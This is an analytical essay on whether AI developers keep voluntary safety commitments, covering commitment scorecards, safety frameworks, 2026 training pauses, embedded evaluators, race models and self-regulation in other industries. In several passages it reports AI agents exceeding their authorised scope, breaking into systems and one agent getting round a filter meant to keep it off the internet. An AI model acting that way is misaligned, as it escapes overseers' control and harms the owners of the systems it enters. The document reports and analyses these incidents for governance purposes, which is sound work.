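In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original text, and gave every company one point or none on each. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and news reports didn't count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest.

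The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as widely:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they make neither; the eight that do averaged 84% |
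| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
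| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | No more than six companies scored anything |

There are two figures for model weights because the study gives the software company Palantir zero in its text but full marks in its table. The average is very low either way.

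Commercial interest explains some of this pattern, because reporting what a model can do also advertises it, while a safety evaluation may reveal something embarrassing. But that can't be the whole explanation. Rewards for reporting flaws cost little and work better when people know about them, yet half the companies showed no sign of offering any for their AI systems.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly not disclose how.

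A high score can also mislead, because companies earned points for describing a practice, whether or not it worked. The commitments were often worded too vaguely to support a stricter test. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for partnering with child-safety groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

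The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the early group's business better. If so, many of those companies may have promised what they were going to do anyway. The July 2023 version also applied only to models more powerful than any released by then, so a company that never released such a model could have kept its promises without doing anything.

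The study recommends that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside the actions it has taken on them. Such reports would be an easy improvement, though companies would still be assessing their own compliance.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, the French developer Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

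The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless reduced, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. This was a big improvement on the White House text because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published a framework.

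Three leading developers had frameworks before they signed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI published only a draft that month and finished it in August. Bengio and colleagues' count of 12 companies for 2025 includes some that only updated an older framework, so it doesn't show how many signatories met the deadline.

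Chinese companies made similar promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Another five signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but hasn't published the results, so outsiders can't judge how well it kept its promise.

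Publishing a framework is the easy part of the Seoul promise, since each company still sets and applies its own thresholds and can rewrite the document. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier developers the weakest in design. He includes them because, in practice, they govern the most capable systems. His ratings are one person's judgement, but his low rating of voluntary commitments is hard to dispute.

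Zhang and colleagues note that since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. This may encourage companies to promise less in the framework the law requires than elsewhere. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the Californian law alongside its main policy. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company would find hard to game.

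### Why did Anthropic drop its pledge to pause?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the clearest promise in the industry, which was to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed that pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

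Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer pauses, its customers can move to less careful developers, which then set the pace for everyone. The company also argued that some of the safeguards it had promised for very capable models were beyond what one company could achieve. For instance, a developer that wants to keep out a major state's hackers probably needs help from its own government.

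This argument is reasonable for one company, but it would not work as a rule for the whole industry. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, those without such a lead would never have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition will seldom be met.

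Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports an argument by Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, that the race between AI developers might have stayed milder if they had campaigned to make their promises legally binding. On this view, they helped create the problem they now use as an excuse. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic than to most of its rivals, since Amodei asked the US Senate for mandatory testing and auditing in 2023 and in 2025 publicly opposed the attempt to block state AI laws.

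In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly. The new version also relies on regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed several of them. So outsiders now know more about the risks Anthropic is taking, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop if those risks get too high.

### The pauses of 2026

By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI held that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, both companies held back some of their own work.

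OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for deployment for two weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic was not stopping training altogether.

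OpenAI went further in late September after an agent in a training run got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

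OpenAI gave up a product launch in a very competitive market because of its own tests. Supporters of voluntary safety can fairly say that no regulator could have acted much faster.

But shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was partly good business. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, particularly if it might break into someone else's computers. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it could keep competing with its rivals. A harder test of a company's safety promises would be a model that does exactly what its paying users ask but puts other people at risk.

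### Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a programme for slowing AI development and gave two reasons for it. AI had started to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weaker models of the time, whereas they can learn a great deal from today's.

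His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. It couldn't have taken the others without partners, but the first is also the only one that doesn't require a company to slow down.

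The second essay, published at the end of November, did include a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the overall pace of progress. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

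A six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its nearest rival. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have been satisfied with its safeguards, but its releases show that one company's restraint needn't slow the others.

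Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a new model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its own waiting period experimental and may extend it, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company will accept when its rivals must accept it too.

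Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argue that the whole programme is self-serving because it would protect large developers from newcomers. This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, but it doesn't explain the delay very well. A company gains nothing directly by training its own model later, though it might gain indirectly if the delay wins it customers, staff or influence over the law.

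### Who got employee-like access?

The promise on evaluators is easier to check than most because the evaluators can describe what they received. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same pledge as Anthropic on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff got company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of things like customer data and some details of how the models are built.

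OpenAI announced its version, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November. It chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which makes it harder for OpenAI to exaggerate how much the evaluators saw.

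OpenAI's embedded evaluators work under considerable limits. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give a worried employee good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

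Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent assessment, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. In his piece on Amodei's second essay, he says that neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

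Financial ties complicate the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess, yet it has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative. That averages $200 million a year, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. The magazine also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This connection is much weaker than a direct payment, but METR's readers should know about it.

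### What happens when a promise gets expensive?

These acts of restraint show that a frontier developer can slow down voluntarily and survive, at least for a few weeks. They are weak evidence of what a less cautious company would do. Anthropic's founders wanted it to be known for safety, so it was more likely than most to show restraint. OpenAI acted under intense scrutiny, and California's attorney general sued it in November over what he called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company with neither Anthropic's culture nor OpenAI's bad publicity might have carried on, and the public might never have heard about it.

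Judging by the White House scores, companies can differ widely in how well they keep their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing AI safely, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. A voluntary system needs even the least careful developer of dangerous models to behave well, so the lowest scores matter more than the average. Some low scorers, such as Apple, weren't building frontier models, but a future frontier developer could easily resemble them.

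The record is short, but it suggests that a company will usually keep a safety promise that delays it by a few weeks, especially after a public embarrassment. If keeping the promise would mean losing a competitive lead or exposing trade secrets, the company is more likely to rewrite it or interpret it narrowly than to break it openly. Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause, and OpenAI seems to have interpreted "employee-like access" narrowly. Governments should therefore expect such promises to be weakest when they would matter most, in a close race to release a valuable but dangerous model.

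Written promises also don't reliably predict when companies will show restraint. Anthropic paused some training about six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, and it delayed its next model without having promised to. This is somewhat encouraging about Anthropic, but it makes planning difficult for governments, which can't tell in advance when a company will choose caution.

Better evidence would come from a company that held back a finished, profitable model for many months while a rival sold an equally good one. Anthropic came fairly close with Claude Mythos, but The Next Web notes that the company first withheld the model from the public and then released it.

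In his second essay, Amodei still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion about its own product, possibly when it had the most to lose by stopping. Amodei accepts the general point in the same essay: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

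## When do companies stay safe without being forced to?

Companies usually keep up safe practices voluntarily when others can see what they are doing and they would lose more than they gain by cheating. AI developers' promises have been weakest when safety would mean losing a lead, as economic models of races also predict. Several other industries have tried self-regulation, with widely varying results. The most successful, American nuclear power, had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a reactor.

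### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Responsive regulation is the best-known theory of how to combine a friendly regulator with firm rules. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) recommends a mixture of persuasion and sanctions. An inspector who finds a problem begins with advice. If the company ignores it, the regulator issues a formal warning, then fines the company, then prosecutes it, and finally suspends or removes its licence. Braithwaite draws these steps as a pyramid because a regulator should settle most cases at the bottom. If the company starts complying, the regulator treats it gently again.

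This strategy suits a regulator that can't tell in advance which companies are honest. Harsh treatment from the start would annoy the many companies willing to comply, while endless patience would reward those that aren't. Braithwaite (1990), in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, describes the ideal regulator as a "Benign Big Gun", which can speak softly because it carries a big stick. He also considers a range of milder sanctions crucial. Companies know that an official whose only power is to ban a product will hesitate to use it over a late report.

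Supporters of light rules can fairly cite this theory as a reason to start with cooperation, but cooperation is only the bottom of the pyramid. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that companies cooperate there partly because they can see that the regulator could escalate. Britain's AISI can advise and warn developers but can't escalate further, whereas the European Commission has most of the pyramid's powers, at least on paper.

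The theory has two weaknesses that matter for AI. The first is that a regulator can't respond to a violation it doesn't know about. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) notes that there are extensive studies of how inspectors negotiate once on site, but that a regulator also has to work out where to send them. The second is that escalation takes time. In one of Braithwaite's examples, Australian nursing homes, an inspector who has given a warning can come back a month later to see whether the home has improved. A warning and a second visit are no use if a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model. For irreversible harm, a regulator would need to start much higher up the pyramid.

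### How big does the stick have to be?

In this example with invented figures, two firms race to build a product, and the winner earns 100. Taking safety precautions costs a firm 5. If both firms take precautions, or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one does, the other is faster and wins 80% of the time. But a winner that skipped precautions has a 20% chance of an accident that destroys everything it has won.

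The table shows what a firm earns on average.

| | Rival is careful | Rival skips safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 45 | 15 |
| Firm skips safety | 64 | 40 |

If both firms are careful, each wins 50 on average and pays 5 for safety, leaving 45. If only one skips safety, it wins 80 on average but loses a fifth of that to accidents, leaving 64, while its careful rival wins 20 and pays 5, leaving 15. If both skip safety, each wins 50 and loses a fifth, leaving 40.

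Each firm earns 45 if both stay safe and 40 if both skip safety. But whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by skipping safety, so without a penalty both will skip it.

Suppose an authority fines firms that skip safety. A firm gains 19 (64 minus 45) by skipping safety when its rival is careful, so an expected penalty above 19 makes mutual safety stable, because neither firm wants to be the first to cheat. When the rival also skips safety, the gain is 25 (40 minus 15), so an expected penalty above 25 makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 100, the authority would have to catch and punish more than 19% of violations to pass the first threshold and more than 25% to pass the second.

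A mild regime can therefore work if the authority catches enough violators and fines every one it catches. An authority that catches a quarter of violators doesn't need to inspect everything or approve every product. But if it fines only half the violators it catches, it has to catch twice as many. And if the maximum fine is 15, the firms will skip safety even if they are sure to be caught.

Between 19 and 25, each firm wants to be careful only if it expects the other to be. Voluntary promises and visible audits could be most useful in this range, because they can reassure each firm that its rival will be careful. Below 19, a promise to be careful means little, since each firm gains by breaking its promise even if the other keeps its own.

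The necessary penalty also grows with the prize. If winning is worth 1,000 and nothing else changes, a firm gains 145 by skipping safety against a careful rival, so a fine of 100 would be too small even if detection were certain. This is a good argument for tying fines to a company's turnover, as the EU does, although a frontier developer's current turnover may be much smaller than the prize it hopes to win.

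The example leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose each accident also costs the public 1,000. Two careless firms would then impose an average loss of 200 on everyone else to save 10 in safety costs. The penalty needed to deter them would stay the same, because they ignore this harm, but setting it too low would be much worse.

### Models of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) develops a richer model of the same problem. Firms race over many rounds and over time copy the strategies that earn the most. A firm that skips safety precautions advances *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has probability *p* of losing the prize if it wins.

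Suppose two firms are competing for a prize that is close and very large. If both are careful, they share the prize. If both are careless, they also share it, but they reach it *s* times as fast and have a probability *p* of losing it. The careless pair therefore does better than the careful pair if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which means that *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*.

The other boundary depends on which strategy spreads. A careless firm wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A careful firm wins half a prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Carelessness therefore has a threefold advantage in addition to its speed, so carefulness spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

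If skipping safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are about 33% and 78%, which gives three zones:

- Below 33%, firms skip safety and are collectively better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, firms would be better off if they were all careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, the danger to the firm itself is so great that carefulness spreads without any regulation.

In this model, only the middle zone needs a regulator. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same boundaries for short races and treats long races separately.

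*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the model to examine whether voluntary commitments can replace regulation. It finds that punishing every firm that skips safety helps in the middle zone but does harm in the low-risk zone, where it suppresses risk-taking that would have been beneficial. A government would need to know which zone it was in, and often can't until people are already using the technology.

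One proposed solution lets two firms choose, before a race, whether to commit to safety. If both commit and one then cheats, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A firm that declines to commit can skip safety without punishment. In simulations, this gave the best result for the firms in all three zones. At low risk, most firms openly declined to commit. At higher risk, the firms that did best at first committed, punished cheats, and skipped safety against any rival that refused to commit. At still higher risk, firms were careful without any agreement.

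The model supports voluntary commitments, but only joining is voluntary. Once a firm joins, the agreement is binding and breaking it brings a penalty. When punishment was inefficient, some firms in the model joined and then broke the agreement. The AI companies' promises to the White House and at Seoul had no such penalty, so the model offers little support for them.

Two features of the model make it hard to apply to frontier AI. The outcome in its low-risk zone is "better" only for the racing firms. In the worked example, if the chance of an accident were 5%, two careless firms would together earn 95 instead of 90 but impose an average loss of 50 on the public. The model also relies on careful firms becoming careless when a rival refuses to commit. This may pressure the rival effectively, but it would be an alarming way to manage a technology whose accidents could harm everyone.

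*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the field for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. Several frontier developers already sell competing models, so coming second still has some value. Shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could make the race even less intense.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence of how people behave in AI races. The experiment paired up 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice also raised a player's own chance of losing out at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

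The experiment's main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the original predictions failed, so the results need repeating, and company boards may behave differently from paid volunteers. If the patterns hold, warning developers about the dangers to themselves may achieve less than assuring them that their rivals aren't neglecting safety.

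### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme Canadian companies had started, and made it a condition of membership.

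The programme contained over 100 management practices, which specified activities rather than results. For example, a member had to work continually on reducing its waste but chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

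*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether self-regulation worked in the chemical industry. American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The study used these reports for 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted the releases by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

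They found that companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and that members improved no faster than non-members. In some of their calculations members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' progress could have concluded that the programme was a success.

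The study may understate the programme's benefits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. Routine emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, so the programme may have improved emergency planning without affecting these figures. The US national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico judged Responsible Care more favourably, citing an analysis in which executives from leading firms put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. But if that pressure was strong, it is surprising that it had no visible effect on emissions.

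King and Lenox suggest that membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen", since outsiders could no longer easily tell them from careful companies. The industry later tightened the programme. In 2002 an industry representative told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

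Responsible Care closely resembles the safety frameworks of AI companies, which also let each company set its own thresholds and judge whether it has met them. The main difference is that a law forced every large chemical plant, member or not, to publish comparable figures. Researchers could expose the failure of Responsible Care only because they had those figures. No such figures exist for frontier AI developers, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

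### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the American nuclear industry into policing itself. That December its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that sets standards and inspects plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) recounts INPO's surprising success. The title fits the industry well, since an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against them all.

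The Deepwater Horizon commission described in 2011 how INPO worked. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. Some were permanent INPO staff, and others came from the inspected company's rivals. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and ended with a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president privately told the heads of all 26 companies every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that received a 5 would shut down.

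INPO also had financial leverage over companies. The industry's mutual insurer took INPO's grades into account and charged well-run plants less. It would quickly have considered withdrawing cover from any company that left INPO. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could recruit inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

INPO was weaker at first. Some members resisted it in its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. The decisive case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including staff asleep on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing authority, to order a shutdown. INPO then criticized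 the company's recovery plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

At Peach Bottom, persuasion and peer pressure failed for over two years before the NRC closed the plant. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and they think INPO may have succeeded because it was backed by enforceable sanctions. The blogger Devanney disagrees, dismissing the NRC's inspectors as paper-pushers and crediting the industry's shared liability for accidents, which gave every operator a reason to watch the others. Both explanations can be true, and Peach Bottom suggests that INPO needed the NRC at least once.

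After INPO began its work, unplanned emergency shutdowns became rarer, and the commission reported a sixfold fall in the industry's collective radiation figures compared with the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

Frontier AI differs from nuclear power in ways that would weaken an AI version of INPO. American nuclear operators mostly weren't competing for one another's customers when they founded INPO, so they could share inspectors and lessons at little commercial cost. AI developers compete directly, and an inspector borrowed from a rival would see valuable secrets. Nuclear engineers also understood reactor failures far better than anyone understands how frontier models could fail. Most importantly, Britain and the United States license nuclear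 plants but not frontier models.

Recent events also raise doubts about whether INPO's success will last. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Many of the others are start-ups that have never run a reactor or seen the benefits of membership. Some say they may join later. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less, which its chair justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. A voluntary body's success can therefore lead the government to relax the oversight that helped make it effective.

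### British banks before the crash

Britain tried a light touch in an industry that could do great damage to people outside it. Before 2008, politicians praised the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, for not burdening the City of London. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, told business leaders that he wanted "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The FSA's governing law also required it to consider Britain's competitive position.

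In September 2007 customers of Northern Rock queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank in well over a century. A year later the government had to rescue some of the country's largest banks. In March 2009 the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, published the Turner Review, which examined what had gone wrong.

Turner traced much of the failure to the FSA's beliefs that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's own managers are best placed to judge its risks. Its officials therefore focused on whether a bank had the right systems and procedures, and paid too little attention to whether its business was dangerous. Northern Rock, for instance, had grown quickly on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, and that borrowing dried up in the summer of 2007. Banks also measured some of their risks with models based on a short run of recent data,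 so the risks looked smallest after a few calm years, just when banks were taking more of them.

The FSA had the legal power to refuse a licence, demand information, fine a bank or restrict its business. In terms of the worked example, the possible penalty was large enough, but the FSA was looking for the wrong thing and was unlikely to penalise a profitable bank that seemed well managed.

A purely voluntary scheme in the United States did no better. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks that joined the scheme assess their own risks. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, banks such as Bear Stearns failed to prepare for a fall in house prices, and the agency's chairman ended the scheme after four years, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

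Light-touch supervision was only one cause of the crisis. Cheap credit and badly designed international rules also contributed, and banks failed in countries with much more intrusive supervisors. Stricter British supervision would probably have reduced the damage but not prevented the crisis.

Bank regulation and AI regulation are most alike in how they measure risk. A supervisor who relies on a bank's own risk model misses whatever the model misses, just as an official who relies on a developer's own safety tests misses whatever the tests miss. But a regulator can order a bank to hold more capital to cover its losses, and a government can put money into a failed bank, while nobody has an equivalent reserve to draw on if an AI system escapes human control.

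### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, aviation regulators have let manufacturers' employees check aircraft on the government's behalf, because the manufacturers have most of the experts. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised this practice in 2011 as an example of industry and government sharing experts. It had some reason to, since flights grew at least tenfold between 1955 and 1991 while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five.

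Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) didn't know how much it had changed. The FAA had also agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

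In its September 2020 report, the US House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing was rushing to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA when they did checks, but Boeing paid them and made decisions about their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of these employees said they perceived undue pressure.

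The 737 MAX is the most worrying of these cases for AI, because the FAA already had what most AI reformers want. It had detailed standards, access to the company, and the power to refuse a certificate or ground a plane. Boeing also had a lot to lose, and the crashes cost it more than $20 billion. None of this was enough when the people checking the plane depended on Boeing and information about a crucial change didn't reach the officials who needed it. In December 2020 Congress strengthened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf. It kept delegation; ending it would have required the FAA to hire thousands of specialists.

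An early test of an AI model can become outdated in the same way. But aviation is easier to regulate, because a crash is impossible to hide and usually leaves recordings that investigators can study. Regulators also grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash, whereas nobody could take every copy of an open-weight model out of use.

### Why did INPO do better?

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King suggests that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. Responsible Care originally had no independent evaluation and little discipline. The FSA and the FAA could discipline companies but relied too much on the companies' own judgement. INPO's inspectors knew the business and didn't work for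 the plant they were inspecting, and INPO could call on both an insurer and a regulator when a company ignored them.

INPO's focus on safety also helped. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for oil drilling while also acting as the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government often adopted those standards as regulations. The companies that signed the White House Accord intend to agree on their own standards, so they face the same temptation to make them weak.

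*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws a more hopeful lesson from aviation and nuclear power. It argues that voluntary bodies can use frontier developers' expertise and money to reduce risk. This seems right as long as these bodies supplement a regulator. The Deepwater Horizon commission, which studied the US nuclear industry's self-policing body, INPO, also concluded that even industries that police themselves well need a strong government presence.

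Four cases are too few to prove a general rule, and the circumstances of each were unusual. Still, the clearest success combined skilled inspectors with severe, believable penalties, as responsive regulation recommends.

### Can reputation, insurers and courts do the punishing?

Supporters of light rules often hope that markets will penalize unsafe companies so that governments don't have to. Reputation is the form of market penalty that requires the least government effort. It works best when customers suffer from a product's faults and can tell safe companies from unsafe ones. A business will avoid an AI agent that deletes its files, but it has much less reason to avoid one that works well for its staff and also helps strangers plan cyber attacks.

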